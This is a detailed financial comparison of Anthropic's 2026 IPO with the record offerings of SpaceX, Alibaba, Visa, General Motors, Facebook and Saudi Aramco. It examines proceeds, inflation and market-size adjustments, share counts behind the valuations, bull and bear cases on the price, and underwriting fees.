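Yahoo, the biggest seller in Alibaba's 2014 IPO, had little choice about selling, so its sale was poor evidence of what it thought the shares were worth. In 2012 Alibaba had bought back 523 million shares from Yahoo for $7.1 billion, or about $13.60 each. The same agreement, which the companies later amended, required Yahoo to sell up to 140 million more shares if Alibaba held an IPO that met certain conditions. Alibaba could choose whether Yahoo sold them to the public or back to Alibaba, at the IPO price less fees. Yahoo got five times as much per share in 2014 as it had in 2012.

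The remaining sellers included governments, investment firms and Alibaba's own staff. The Edge Markets' *China's sovereign fund, Boyu, selling some Alibaba shares* listed 14.3 million shares from China Investment Corporation, a state fund, worth about $970 million at the final price. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, offered 12.75 million shares and his co-founder Joseph Tsai offered 4.25 million. Ma agreed to sell another 2.7 million through the option and Tsai another 0.9 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba IPO*. Including the option, Ma's sales come to about $1.05 billion and Tsai's to $350 million. Anthropic's selling stockholders together sold less than twice as much as Ma did. SoftBank, a Japanese company and Alibaba's largest shareholder, kept its stock.

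Alibaba's offering passed Visa's as soon as it was priced. The Edge Markets called it the largest US sale by any company, but added that it would set a world record only if the underwriters exercised their option to buy more shares. Agricultural Bank of China held that record, having raised $22.1 billion in 2010. Like some comparisons made in 2026, this one counted the option for one offering but not the other, because the bank's figure included its own option. The bank's base offering was about $19.2 billion, so excluding both options, Alibaba already had the world record at pricing.

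### Visa, 2008

Visa priced its IPO on 18 March 2008, selling 406 million shares at $44 each for a total of $17.86 billion. It scheduled the closing for 25 March (Visa, 2008). The Paypers' *Visa raises USD 17.9 billion in record US IPO* (2008) called the IPO the largest share offering in US history. The previous record was the $10.6 billion that AT&T Wireless raised in 2000.

Visa's underwriters had a smaller option than usual, 10% of the base offering instead of 15%. They exercised it two days after pricing, Visa (2008) announced, and bought another 40.6 million shares. The final figures, in Visa's *Form 10-Q* (2008), a quarterly report, are:

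446,600,000 shares × $44 = $19.65 billion

Visa issued all of those shares itself. In that respect its IPO looks much more like SpaceX's than Alibaba's, but it looks very different from SpaceX's in how Visa used the money.

#### The banks that owned Visa

Until October 2007, Visa was a group of five related organisations, and the banks that issued Visa cards were both its members and its customers. Visa's *Form 424B4* (2008), the final prospectus, explains how four of the five became subsidiaries of a new company, Visa Inc. European banks continued to own the fifth, Visa Europe, which held shares in the new company.

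Visa's reorganisation converted memberships into stock. US banks got Class B shares, while Visa Europe and banks in the rest of the world got Class C shares. Only Class A shares were sold to the public. Class B and C shares carried votes only on certain major transactions and where the law required it, so that public shareholders, rather than Visa's biggest customers, would elect a majority of the board.

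The banks generally couldn't sell their shares in the IPO. With limited exceptions, they had to keep their Class C shares for three years, and their Class B shares for three years or until certain lawsuits against Visa ended, whichever came later. They got cash instead from Visa, whose certificate of incorporation required it to buy back part of their stock with money from the IPO.

#### Where Visa's $19 billion went

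After fees and expenses Visa had $19.06 billion. Almost all of it already had a destination:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Redeeming US banks' Class B shares, March 2008 | $6.62 billion |
| Redeeming Class C shares of banks outside Europe, March 2008 | $6.83 billion |
| Redeeming shares of Visa Europe, planned for October 2008 | about $2.6 billion |
| Account for lawsuits | $3.0 billion |
| Total | about $19.1 billion |

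The redemptions come to about $16.1 billion, or 84% of the net proceeds. Visa carried out the March redemptions three days after the IPO closed. It paid $42.77 a share, the $44 offer price less the underwriters' fee, so the banks received what they would have got by selling through the underwriters.

JPMorgan's securities arm was one of the two lead underwriters of Visa's offering, and the parent bank owned more than 10% of Visa's Class B shares. If Visa redeemed each bank's shares in proportion to its holdings, JPMorgan received more than $660 million from the redemption on top of its underwriting fees.

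#### The account for lawsuits

Visa faced large legal claims from the years when the banks ran it. In the year to September 2007, it set aside $1.9 billion for a settlement with its competitor American Express and $650 million for a case brought by Discover, another card company. These provisions pushed it to a loss of $861 million for the year, calculated as if the new company had already existed.

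New investors might have been unwilling to pay for old disputes, so Visa created what it called a retrospective responsibility plan, which left the cost of certain lawsuits with its US member banks. Visa put $3.0 billion from the IPO into a restricted escrow account, from which it could pay settlements and judgments.

By itself, the account would not have put the cost on the US banks, because the cash belonged to Visa and so indirectly to all its shareholders. Visa shifted the cost by changing what a Class B share was worth. Each one would eventually convert into about 0.71 of a Class A share instead of a whole one. The US banks had 245.5 million Class B shares left after the redemption, which would now become only 175.4 million Class A shares:

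70.1 million lost shares × $42.77 = $3.0 billion

The banks therefore gave up stock worth exactly as much as the cash in the account. If Visa had to add money later, the conversion rate would fall again. If money was left over when the lawsuits ended, Visa would take it back and the rate would rise.

Visa funded the account on 31 March 2008, and its balance sheet for that date shows that $945 million had already been paid out. In December, Visa (2008) added $1.1 billion, again at the US banks' expense. Its chief executive, Joseph Saunders, said this had the same effect as buying back $1.1 billion of Class B stock.

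Visa raised $19.65 billion in its IPO and, as planned, kept almost none of it for its business. The IPO's main purpose was to move about half of the economic interest in Visa from banks to public shareholders. Visa was profitable and didn't need much capital, whereas Anthropic and SpaceX went public with enormous computing bills ahead of them.

### General Motors, 2010

General Motors went through bankruptcy in 2009 with about $50 billion of support from the US government, which ended up with 61% of the carmaker's common stock. The IPO was the government's first chance to recover a large part of that money.

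On 17 November 2010 GM's owners priced 478 million common shares at $33, or $15.77 billion. The underwriters then used their full option to buy another 71.7 million, which raised the total to $18.14 billion. The Treasury sold 412.3 million shares for $13.6 billion before fees, which cut its stake to 33%. The other two sellers were a trust that paid for retired car workers' health care, which sold about $3.4 billion, and the Canadian government, which had helped rescue GM and sold about $1.2 billion.

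GM did raise some money for itself by selling preferred shares at the same time. These paid a fixed dividend and would convert into common stock three years later. Including shares sold under the underwriters' option, GM sold 100 million of them at $50 each, for $5.0 billion. It planned to use the proceeds and existing cash to top up its pension plans and buy back $2.1 billion of older preferred stock from the Treasury.

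Some news reports added the two sales together and called GM's offering the largest IPO ever, at $23.1 billion. That total exceeded Visa's $19.65 billion and Agricultural Bank of China's $22.1 billion, but GM's common stock alone raised less than either. If the combined total counts, Alibaba set its record four years later only with its final total, because its base offering raised less than $23.1 billion.

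GM's $18.14 billion, which excludes its preferred shares, is the better figure to compare with Visa's and Alibaba's. An IPO total normally covers only the stock that is going public, and the preferred shares were a different security with a different price. There is still more reason to count them than Anthropic's private placement, since ordinary investors could buy them.

### Facebook, 2012

Facebook priced its IPO on 17 May 2012 at $38 a share. The company sold 180 million shares for $6.84 billion, and existing holders sold 241.2 million for $9.17 billion. The total was $16.01 billion.

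Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sold 30.2 million shares for about $1.15 billion, mostly to pay the tax on stock options he was exercising. The other sellers were mainly early investors. Facebook planned to use its part of the proceeds for working capital and other general purposes.

Facebook is the only company in this comparison whose underwriters did not use their option to buy more shares. The option covered 63.2 million shares at the $38 offer price, or $2.4 billion. The stock soon fell below that price, so the underwriters bought shares on the exchange instead. If they had used the option, Facebook's offering would have totaled $18.4 billion, slightly more than GM's.

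### Saudi Aramco, 2019

Saudi Aramco's IPO was the largest in the world for more than six years, until SpaceX broke the record. Aramco held its IPO in Riyadh and did not register the shares with the SEC.

The Saudi government sold 3 billion shares of Saudi Aramco in December 2019 at 32 riyals (about $8.53) each, raising $25.6 billion. The over-allotment option added 450 million shares in January 2020, bringing the total to $29.4 billion. The base offering was only 1.5% of the company. *Charting the world’s biggest IPOs as Anthropic overtakes SpaceX* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dominican Republic Post, gives the company's valuation at the time as about $1.7 trillion.

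Aramco received none of the money because the government owned all the shares. The government intended to pass the money to the Public Investment Fund, its sovereign wealth fund, to invest in industries other than oil.

### The offerings ranked by total gross proceeds

The ranking below uses final totals, including any option shares that the underwriters bought. The figure for Anthropic's plan assumes the top of the price range and full use of the option. Only completed US offerings have a rank.

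| Rank | Offering | Base offering | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, result (2026) | $81.34 billion | $93.54 billion |
| 2 | SpaceX (2026) | $75.00 billion | $86.25 billion |
| – | Anthropic, plan (2026) | $64.35 billion | up to $74.00 billion |
| – | Saudi Aramco (2019, Riyadh) | $25.60 billion | $29.44 billion |
| 3 | Alibaba (2014) | $21.77 billion | $25.03 billion |
| 4 | Visa (2008) | $17.86 billion | $19.65 billion |
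| 5 | General Motors, common stock (2010) | $15.77 billion | $18.14 billion |
| 6 | Facebook (2012) | $16.01 billion | $16.01 billion |

The table leaves out SK Hynix's $26.5 billion Nasdaq sale, the largest US listing by a foreign company, because it was not strictly an IPO. Counting it would push Alibaba down to fourth.

Anthropic's planned offering would have ranked second with or without the underwriters' options. If the offerings are ranked by base size instead of final total, the only change is that Facebook moves ahead of GM, because GM's underwriters used their option and Facebook's didn't.

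The gap between the two 2026 offerings and the rest is far larger than any gap among the older ones. These are the multiples for Anthropic:

| Compared with | Anthropic's plan | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, base offerings | 3.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Alibaba, with options | 3.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Visa, base offerings | 3.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Visa, with options | 3.8 times | 4.8 times |

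Including the options doesn't change the multiples for Alibaba, because Anthropic and Alibaba both had a 15% option. It widens Anthropic's lead over Visa, which had a 10% option.

Mixing final totals with planned or base amounts gives very different ratios. Anthropic's final $93.5 billion is 4.3 times Alibaba's base offering, but its planned $64.4 billion is only 2.6 times Alibaba's final total.

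Alibaba, Visa, GM and Facebook raised a total of $78.8 billion, including over-allotment options. Anthropic raised more than the four combined, but its planned offering would have raised about $5 billion less than they did, even with the option fully exercised. These sums are not adjusted for inflation.

### The offerings ranked by money the company received

The table excludes money from shares sold by existing holders and from sales alongside the IPO, such as Anthropic's private placement and GM's preferred stock. The amounts include option shares and are before fees. The amount for Anthropic's plan is based on the company issuing all the option shares, as it did in the actual offering.

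| Rank | Offering | Received by the company | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, result | $91.58 billion | 98% |
| 2 | SpaceX | $86.25 billion | 100% |
| – | Anthropic, plan | up to $72.16 billion | 98% |
| 3 | Visa | $19.65 billion | 100% |
| 4 | Alibaba | $10.15 billion | 41% |
| 5 | Facebook | $6.84 billion | 43% |
| 6 | General Motors | none | 0% |
| – | Saudi Aramco | none | 0% |

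Visa moves above Alibaba when the offerings are ranked by how much money the company itself raised. Alibaba's offering was $5.4 billion larger, but $14.9 billion of it went to Yahoo and the other selling shareholders. Facebook passes GM for a similar reason, and Aramco drops from just below Anthropic's planned offering to the bottom of the table.

Anthropic and SpaceX keep their positions when the offerings are ranked by the money each company received, and their lead over Alibaba is much larger. Anthropic's plan would have brought the company 7.1 times as much as Alibaba received, and the actual offering brought it 9.0 times as much. The multiples over Visa are 3.7 and 4.7, slightly lower than in the ranking by total size, because existing holders sold about 2% of Anthropic's offering and none of Visa's.

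Anthropic ranked first in this table only because existing holders supplied so few of the shares in its offering. It received $5.3 billion more than SpaceX, the value of about 64 million shares at $83. If existing holders had supplied 8% of the shares instead of 2%, with the total unchanged, SpaceX would have ranked first. With Alibaba's split between company and existing holders, Anthropic would have received about $38 billion, still almost twice Visa's figure.

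Even when an IPO includes only a small secondary sale, early investors and employees can usually sell their stock on the exchange later, once any lock-up has ended. Like secondary sales in the IPO, these later sales raise no money for the company, but they don't count toward the size of the IPO. The older offerings look more generous to insiders partly because so much of the selling happened on the first day.

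Visa's third place depends on counting the $16.1 billion for share redemptions. Without it, Visa's total falls to about $3.6 billion before fees, below Alibaba's and Facebook's. Most of that $3.6 billion went into the account for lawsuits.

Alibaba's contract with Yahoo allowed it to buy the 140 million shares itself at the IPO price less fees. If it had done so, and had paid for them by selling 140 million extra new shares to the public, its receipts from the offering would have been $19.67 billion instead of $10.15 billion, just enough to put it back ahead of Visa. The IPO would still have been the same size, Yahoo would have received about the same amount, and Alibaba would have ended up with about the same cash and the same number of shares outstanding.

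## The offerings relative to inflation, the stock market and company value

When Visa and Alibaba went public, a dollar bought more than it did in 2026 and the US stock market was much smaller. Comparing the original dollar amounts therefore understates the relative size of the older offerings.

### Adjusting for inflation

The usual correction uses the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the prices that US households pay:

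Amount in 2026 dollars = original amount × (CPI in October 2026 ÷ CPI in the month of the IPO)

The index stood at 213.5 in March 2008, 238.0 in September 2014 and 276.6 in October 2021. The latest increase comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026), which puts the October 2026 index at about 276.6 × 1.22, or 337.4. For Visa, the calculation is:

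$19.65 billion × (337.4 ÷ 213.5) = $31.1 billion

The same method gives these figures for the other offerings, with option shares included:

| Offering | Original total | In October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco (2019, Riyadh) | $29.4 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Alibaba (2014) | $25.0 billion | $35.5 billion |
| Visa (2008) | $19.7 billion | $31.1 billion |
| General Motors, common stock (2010) | $18.1 billion | $28.0 billion |
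| Facebook (2012) | $16.0 billion | $23.5 billion |

Anthropic's offering was 3.7 times the size of Alibaba's in unadjusted dollars and 2.6 times after adjusting for inflation. It was 4.8 times the size of Visa's before the adjustment and 3.0 times after. The adjustment hardly changes SpaceX's total because prices rose only about 1% between June and October.

Adjusting for inflation doesn't change the order of the offerings, but it reverses one earlier comparison. Alibaba, Visa, GM and Facebook together raised $78.8 billion, less than Anthropic raised alone. In 2026 dollars, they raised $118.0 billion, more than Anthropic.

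### Adjusting for the size of the stock market

Dividing each offering by the value of all US stocks gives a better idea of how much of investors' money it absorbed than adjusting for consumer prices does, because the buyers are choosing between stocks rather than consumer goods.

Estimates of that value differ by several percent, depending on which companies they include. The table uses rounded estimates, and the one for 2026 is the least certain because share prices swung sharply that autumn.

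| Offering | Total raised | US stock market | Part of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, result | $93.5 billion | about $70 trillion | 0.13% |
| SpaceX | $86.3 billion | about $70 trillion | 0.12% |
| Visa | $19.7 billion | about $17 trillion | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, plan | up to $74.0 billion | about $70 trillion | 0.11% |
| Alibaba | $25.0 billion | about $25 trillion | 0.10% |

Relative to the total value of the stock market, Anthropic's offering falls from 4.8 times the size of Visa's to about 1.2 times, and from 3.7 times the size of Alibaba's to 1.3 times. Visa also moves ahead of Alibaba, but the estimates are too rough to show whether Visa's offering was larger than SpaceX's. Anthropic stays first unless the market was worth more than about $81 trillion in November 2026, which is unlikely after a sell-off. The offering Anthropic originally planned would have ranked below Visa's.

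### Adjusting for the year's other IPOs

Visa raised a much larger share of its year's IPO proceeds than the other offerings compared here. Its base offering of $17.9 billion was 78% of the about $22.8 billion raised by US IPOs in 2008, according to Ritter's tables. Alibaba's base offering was about 26% of Renaissance Capital's total for 2014.

Anthropic accounted for a smaller share of its year's IPO proceeds than Visa did, whatever the full-year total for 2026. Anthropic and SpaceX raised $156.3 billion in their base offerings, so even if no other company had gone public, Anthropic's share would have been 52% and SpaceX's 48%. If all the other IPOs of 2026 raised $44 billion, Renaissance's total for 2025, their shares would be about 41% and 37%.

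Of the three adjustments, only this one moves Anthropic out of first place, but it is also the least informative about Anthropic. Visa's percentage is so high because the financial crisis had nearly shut the IPO market, and Anthropic's is lower partly because SpaceX listed in the same year.

### Company value at the offer price

SpaceX holds the record for the highest valuation of a company going public in the United States. It sought a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to Nolan. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.11 trillion counting basic shares and $1.51 trillion fully diluted, both below SpaceX's valuation.

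| Company | Offer price | Basic value | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $135 | about $1.75 trillion (type of count not given) | – |
| Anthropic | $83 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Alibaba | $68 | about $168 billion | – |
| Facebook | $38 | about $81 billion | about $104 billion |
| Visa | $44 | about $36 billion | – |

Anthropic's first-day value also stayed below SpaceX's. Its shares opened at $111.50, which put its fully diluted value at about $2.0 trillion, while SpaceX had finished its own first day at $2.1 trillion. Both valuations are from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story.

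The story also called Anthropic the second business to debut at more than a trillion dollars, after SpaceX. That is true only of US listings, because Saudi Aramco was worth about $1.7 trillion when it listed in Riyadh in 2019. Inflation matters more for company value than it did for money raised. In 2026 dollars, Aramco was worth about $2.2 trillion at its offer price, more than SpaceX was at its own.

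### Why $97.17 a share meant both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion

Bhuiyan's valuation of $1.3 trillion and the Associated Press's of $1.75 trillion both use the first day's closing price. The share counts behind both figures are in the final prospectus, and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists them.

With the underwriters' option exercised in full, Anthropic had 13,366,642,276 shares outstanding:

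13.37 billion × $97.17 = $1.30 trillion

The prospectus also lists the further shares that Anthropic's stock plans and other agreements could create. By Cape Fear Advisors' sum, they bring the count to 18,137,587,875:

18.14 billion × $97.17 = $1.76 trillion

So neither report was wrong. The first used the basic count, and the second used the fully diluted one.

Nearly a third of the extra shares come from convertible notes through which Amazon lent Anthropic money years earlier. The notes convert into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each. Some converted at the IPO, but a 12% ownership cap limits how many can convert at one time. Amazon chose not to waive the cap, so notes convertible into another 1.55 billion shares remained. The rest of the difference comes mainly from employees' stock options and unvested stock, shares Anthropic owes under a programme matching employees' donations,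 and shares it held back from acquisitions.

Anthropic's basic share count leaves out too much. With the stock above $80, a lender who can convert notes into shares at $3.37 each will almost certainly do so eventually. Adding only Amazon's remaining notes to the basic count gives about 14.9 billion shares, worth $1.24 trillion at the offer price. The case for counting unvested employee stock is weaker, because employees generally have to stay at the company to receive it.

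A third, smaller share count leaves out the 847 million shares that Anthropic gave to the Public Benefit Fund, which a wholly owned subsidiary holds. These shares are legally outstanding, but accounting rules exclude them because Anthropic in effect owns them itself. Without them and the option shares, the company was worth $1.03 trillion at the offer price.

The choice of share count had already confused people when Anthropic announced its price range. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that valuations in that day's headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The lower figure matches the basic share count at $74, the middle of the price range, and the higher matches the fully diluted count at $78.

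### How much of each company was for sale

The money an IPO raises is the company's value multiplied by the portion sold. Anthropic and SpaceX set records because of their high valuations, even though each sold a small portion of the company.

| Company | Shares sold, with any option | Portion of basic shares |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 447 million | just over half |
| Facebook | 421 million | 20% |
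| Alibaba | 368 million | 15% |
| Anthropic | 1,127 million | 8.4% |
| SpaceX | 639 million | about 5% |

Visa's row counts the banks' shares as the number of public shares they would convert into. SpaceX's percentage assumes about 13 billion shares, which is $1.75 trillion divided by $135 a share. Anthropic's percentage drops to 6.2% on a fully diluted basis. These figures exclude the private placement, which came to a little over 2% of the company.

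At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 6.6 times as much as Alibaba had been, but it raised only 3.7 times as much money because it sold a little more than half as large a portion of the company. Selling 15% of the company at $83 a share would have raised more than $160 billion, though Anthropic probably couldn't have sold that many shares at that price.

Selling only a small portion of a company's stock also means that relatively few buyers set the price. Investors in Anthropic's IPO paid $93.5 billion, and the price they paid valued all of the company's stock at more than $1 trillion, though most of it wasn't for sale.

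### Revenue and profit at listing

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was between about $1.4 billion and $3.1 billion, judging by the quarters on either side, so the total for the twelve months before the IPO was about $35.5 billion.

| Company | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | about $19 billion (one quarter × 4) | – | more than 90 |
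| Anthropic | about $35.5 billion (year to September 2026) | loss of $104 billion (nine months) | 31 basic, 42 diluted |
| Facebook | $3.7 billion (2011) | profit of $1.0 billion | 22 basic, 28 diluted |
| Alibaba | $8.5 billion (year to March 2014) | profit of $3.7 billion | 20 |
| Visa | $5.2 billion (year to September 2007) | loss of $0.9 billion | 7 |

Alibaba and Facebook were profitable when they listed. Alibaba's value was about 45 times its yearly profit, and Facebook's was about 80 times, using its basic share count. Visa had made a loss because of lawsuits. Anthropic also made a loss, so this ratio can't be calculated for it.

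Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, so its revenue over the last twelve months is a poor guide to its current annual revenue. Multiplying the third quarter by four gives $67.8 billion a year. The company's value was 16 times that amount using the basic share count and 22 times using the fully diluted count, both far below SpaceX's multiple of 90.

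In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an October article on what it called the "growth gap", Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to measure how much of each company's price was for growth that hadn't happened yet. It annualised revenue from the last quarter before each IPO and valued it at 8.36 and 6.66 times, the multiples at which investors valued Alphabet's and Meta's revenue in October 2026. It counted the rest of the price as payment for future growth. That share was 62% to 69% for Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, 56% to 65% for Facebook and 91% to 92% for SpaceX. Google and Amazon had listed at prices that included little or no payment for future growth.

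Facebook looks slightly cheaper than Anthropic in that comparison only because the share counts differ. The Facebook figures fit its basic value of $81 billion, but $1.5 trillion is Anthropic's fully diluted value. Using the same count for both reverses the order:

| Part of the price paid for future growth | Basic | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49–59% | 62–70% |
| Facebook | 56–65% | 66–73% |

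The method still favors Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta turn far more of their revenue into profit than Anthropic did, so a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was probably worth less than a dollar of theirs.

### The case that growth justified the price

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, produced the best-known valuation that roughly supported the IPO price. He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in late October, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. His estimate, published before the company had named a price, is within 2% of the fully diluted value at $83 a share.

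Damodaran expected revenue of close to $1 trillion a year by 2036, with an operating margin (the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business) of more than 27%. His range for 2036 revenue ran from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year for ten years to reach $1 trillion from the third quarter's pace.

That was slow compared with Anthropic's recent growth. Its revenue rose from $197 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, also noted that the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude had risen from fewer than 100 to 1,900 in a year. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

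Anthropic was also becoming more efficient. It took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, up from 68 cents a year before, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. That puts computing costs at 58% of revenue, but Damodaran put them at 48% in the latest quarter he had data for. If both figures define computing costs in the same way, Anthropic's efficiency got worse over the summer.

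Mowshowitz also took a favourable view, and called Anthropic profitable based on its cash flow. Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives & Co. said the offer price showed "strong demand among investors". That demand is evidence of what investors would pay for the shares in November 2026, but investors have overpaid for fast-growing companies before.

### The case against the price

Anthropic's losses were the weakest argument against it. About $94.3 billion of the $104 billion it lost in nine months came from revaluing convertible notes and similar items, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). Its operating loss was $1.26 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash.

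The prospectus put the operating loss for the first half of the year at $693 million. Damodaran put it at more than $8 billion, but he seems to have taken the net loss and removed only the charge for the notes.

The trend in Anthropic's results was more worrying than the total. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. The expensive computing was a real cost of growing faster than planned, but without the donation charge Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

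Debt mattered even less than the losses. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), another Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt and described its ability to pay interest and principal as limited. But $6.2 billion is also the principal of Amazon's convertible notes, so this is very probably the same debt. Amazon could exchange those notes for stock worth $152.8 billion at the offer price, so it would have little reason to ask for cash. The exchange would matter more to the other shareholders, who would then own a smaller part of the company.

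#### What the sceptics' models assumed

The research firm New Constructs made the harshest case against the valuation. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) describes the firm's report of 6 October, which estimated the profits needed to justify the $2 trillion valuation that investors then expected. To earn them, Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue by 2035, about 1.4 times the combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle.

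That number is so large partly because New Constructs assumed that Anthropic would keep only 10% of its revenue as operating profit after tax. Damodaran assumed more than 27% before tax, which is about twice New Constructs' margin after tax at ordinary rates. Doubling the margin halves the revenue needed for the same profit, so the two valuations differ on margins at least as much as on growth.

New Constructs' scenario also required revenue to grow by 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and then 56% a year until 2035. Anthropic was on course to meet the 2026 target. The firm's own figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in 2026. Anthropic had made $33.2 billion in revenue by the end of September 2026 and was adding about $20 billion a quarter. Growing by 56% a year for eight years from a base of about $100 billion would be much harder.

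The firm's lowest estimate, $144 billion, looks out of date. It assumed margins would improve to 20% over ten years, and the firm put the 2025 margin at minus 175%, but by the third quarter of 2026 the margin was already about minus 3%. The firm's middle estimate of $1.1 trillion, based on growth of 36% a year, is harder to dismiss. It was well below the $1.51 trillion valuation implied by the price buyers paid.

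Cape Fear Advisors was less hostile and more concerned with how little history there was. It calculated that someone buying at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years if revenue was only $82 billion in the next year and then grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace. US government bonds paid about 5%. If next year's revenue was $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

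Buying at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion adds nearly three percentage points a year, so the slow case returns about 5% to 7.5% annually. The slow case had also become less likely by November, because Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. Even if revenue stopped growing, it would still come close to $82 billion over the following year. Still, 5% to 7.5% is a low return for the risk of owning such a young company.

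Two other sceptics questioned the valuation without offering a forecast of their own. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a research firm that covers private companies, told Reuters that the valuation was not cheap and that the price already reflected much of the expected growth. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, doubted that anyone could forecast the company's cash flows. He argued that valuation models depend far more on their inputs than on their mathematics, and that nobody knows the inputs for a product that barely existed a few years ago. The highest revenue figure in Damodaran's range is more than seven times the lowest, which supports Phalippou's argument.

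#### The spending commitments

The strongest argument against the price was how much Anthropic had promised to spend. Rijo reported that its commitments to buy or lease computing and infrastructure totaled $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, put them at nearly $901 billion.

The contracts total $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, or about $45 billion a year on average. Anthropic was already spending about $39 billion a year on computing, judging by its third-quarter revenue and the $1.72 it earned per dollar of computing.

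But the payments don't fall due evenly. Anthropic owed Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years under a single lease, an average of about $25 billion a year. It had also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business and at least $47.2 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Damodaran gave the company's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, and linked the risk of default to these commitments.

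Anthropic has to make the payments whether or not its customers stay. Its five largest customers provided a quarter of its revenue, and some businesses had already moved to cheaper open-source models. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep producing new ones that people want to pay for. Damodaran thought spending on AI agents might also be cyclical, with companies cutting back in bad times. If revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, Anthropic could probably cover the average payment of $45 billion, but it would have little chance of earning the profits needed to justify a value of $1.5 trillion.

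## Pricing, fees and share performance after listing

A company that sells shares pays its underwriters a fee and usually sells the shares for less than they trade for a day later. Anthropic's fee was about $550 million. By the standard measure, its low offer price cost it about $13.9 billion, or 25 times the fee.

### Underwriting fees

The fee is the difference between what investors pay for a share and what the banks pay the seller. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026), Anthropic's banks kept $0.56122 of each $83 share, or $550 million on the base offering of 980 million shares. Anthropic paid $536.7 million of that and the selling stockholders paid the rest. The uneven per-share amount suggests that Anthropic and the banks agreed on a round total and divided it by the number of shares. SpaceX's fee was also a round total, $500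 million, or 90 cents a share.

| Offering | Base offering | Fee on the base | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $75.0 billion | $500 million | 0.67% |
| Anthropic | $81.3 billion | $550 million | 0.68% |
| General Motors, common stock | $15.8 billion | $118 million | 0.75% |
| Facebook | $16.0 billion | $176 million | 1.1% |
| Alibaba | $21.8 billion | $261 million | 1.2% |
| Visa | $17.9 billion | $500 million | 2.8% |

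Visa's banks earned as much in fees as SpaceX's, though they sold less than a quarter as much stock. The gap in fee rates widens when the over-allotment options are included. Anthropic and SpaceX paid no fee on those shares, so their rates fall to just under 0.6%, while Visa's stays at 2.8%. Visa's total fee rises to $550 million, the same as Anthropic's. Adjusted for inflation, Visa's fee was about $870 million in 2026 dollars.

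SpaceX's quarterly report, as covered by EconoTimes, confirms that the $85.7 billion in its closing statement was what remained of $86.25 billion after $575 million in fees and other costs. Anthropic still raised more, with $91.0 billion left after its underwriting fee.

Small companies pay a far higher percentage in fees, up to 7%. Ritter and Hsuan-Chi Chen found in 2000 that more than 90% of US IPOs raising between $20 million and $80 million paid exactly 7%. At that rate, Anthropic's fee would have been $5.7 billion.

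Large companies pay lower percentage fees mainly because the work doesn't grow in proportion to the deal's size. Bankers check the company's accounts, help write the prospectus and run a roadshow whether they are selling $1 billion of stock or $80 billion. Large companies can also bargain harder because banks want the biggest deals on their records. A company with Anthropic's computing bills will also probably need banks again for loans and bonds, which gives it more bargaining power.

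The banks' risk grows with the size of the deal because they have to buy the shares. But they normally set the price only after collecting orders, so they carry that risk for a short time. Visa may have paid a higher fee because the risk was unusually high. It set its price on 18 March 2008, two days after JPMorgan agreed to rescue the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Visa's owners also had less reason to bargain for a lower fee, since JPMorgan was both a large shareholder and a lead underwriter. GM's main seller, by contrast, was the US Treasury, which had recently bailed out several of the banks it was bargaining with.

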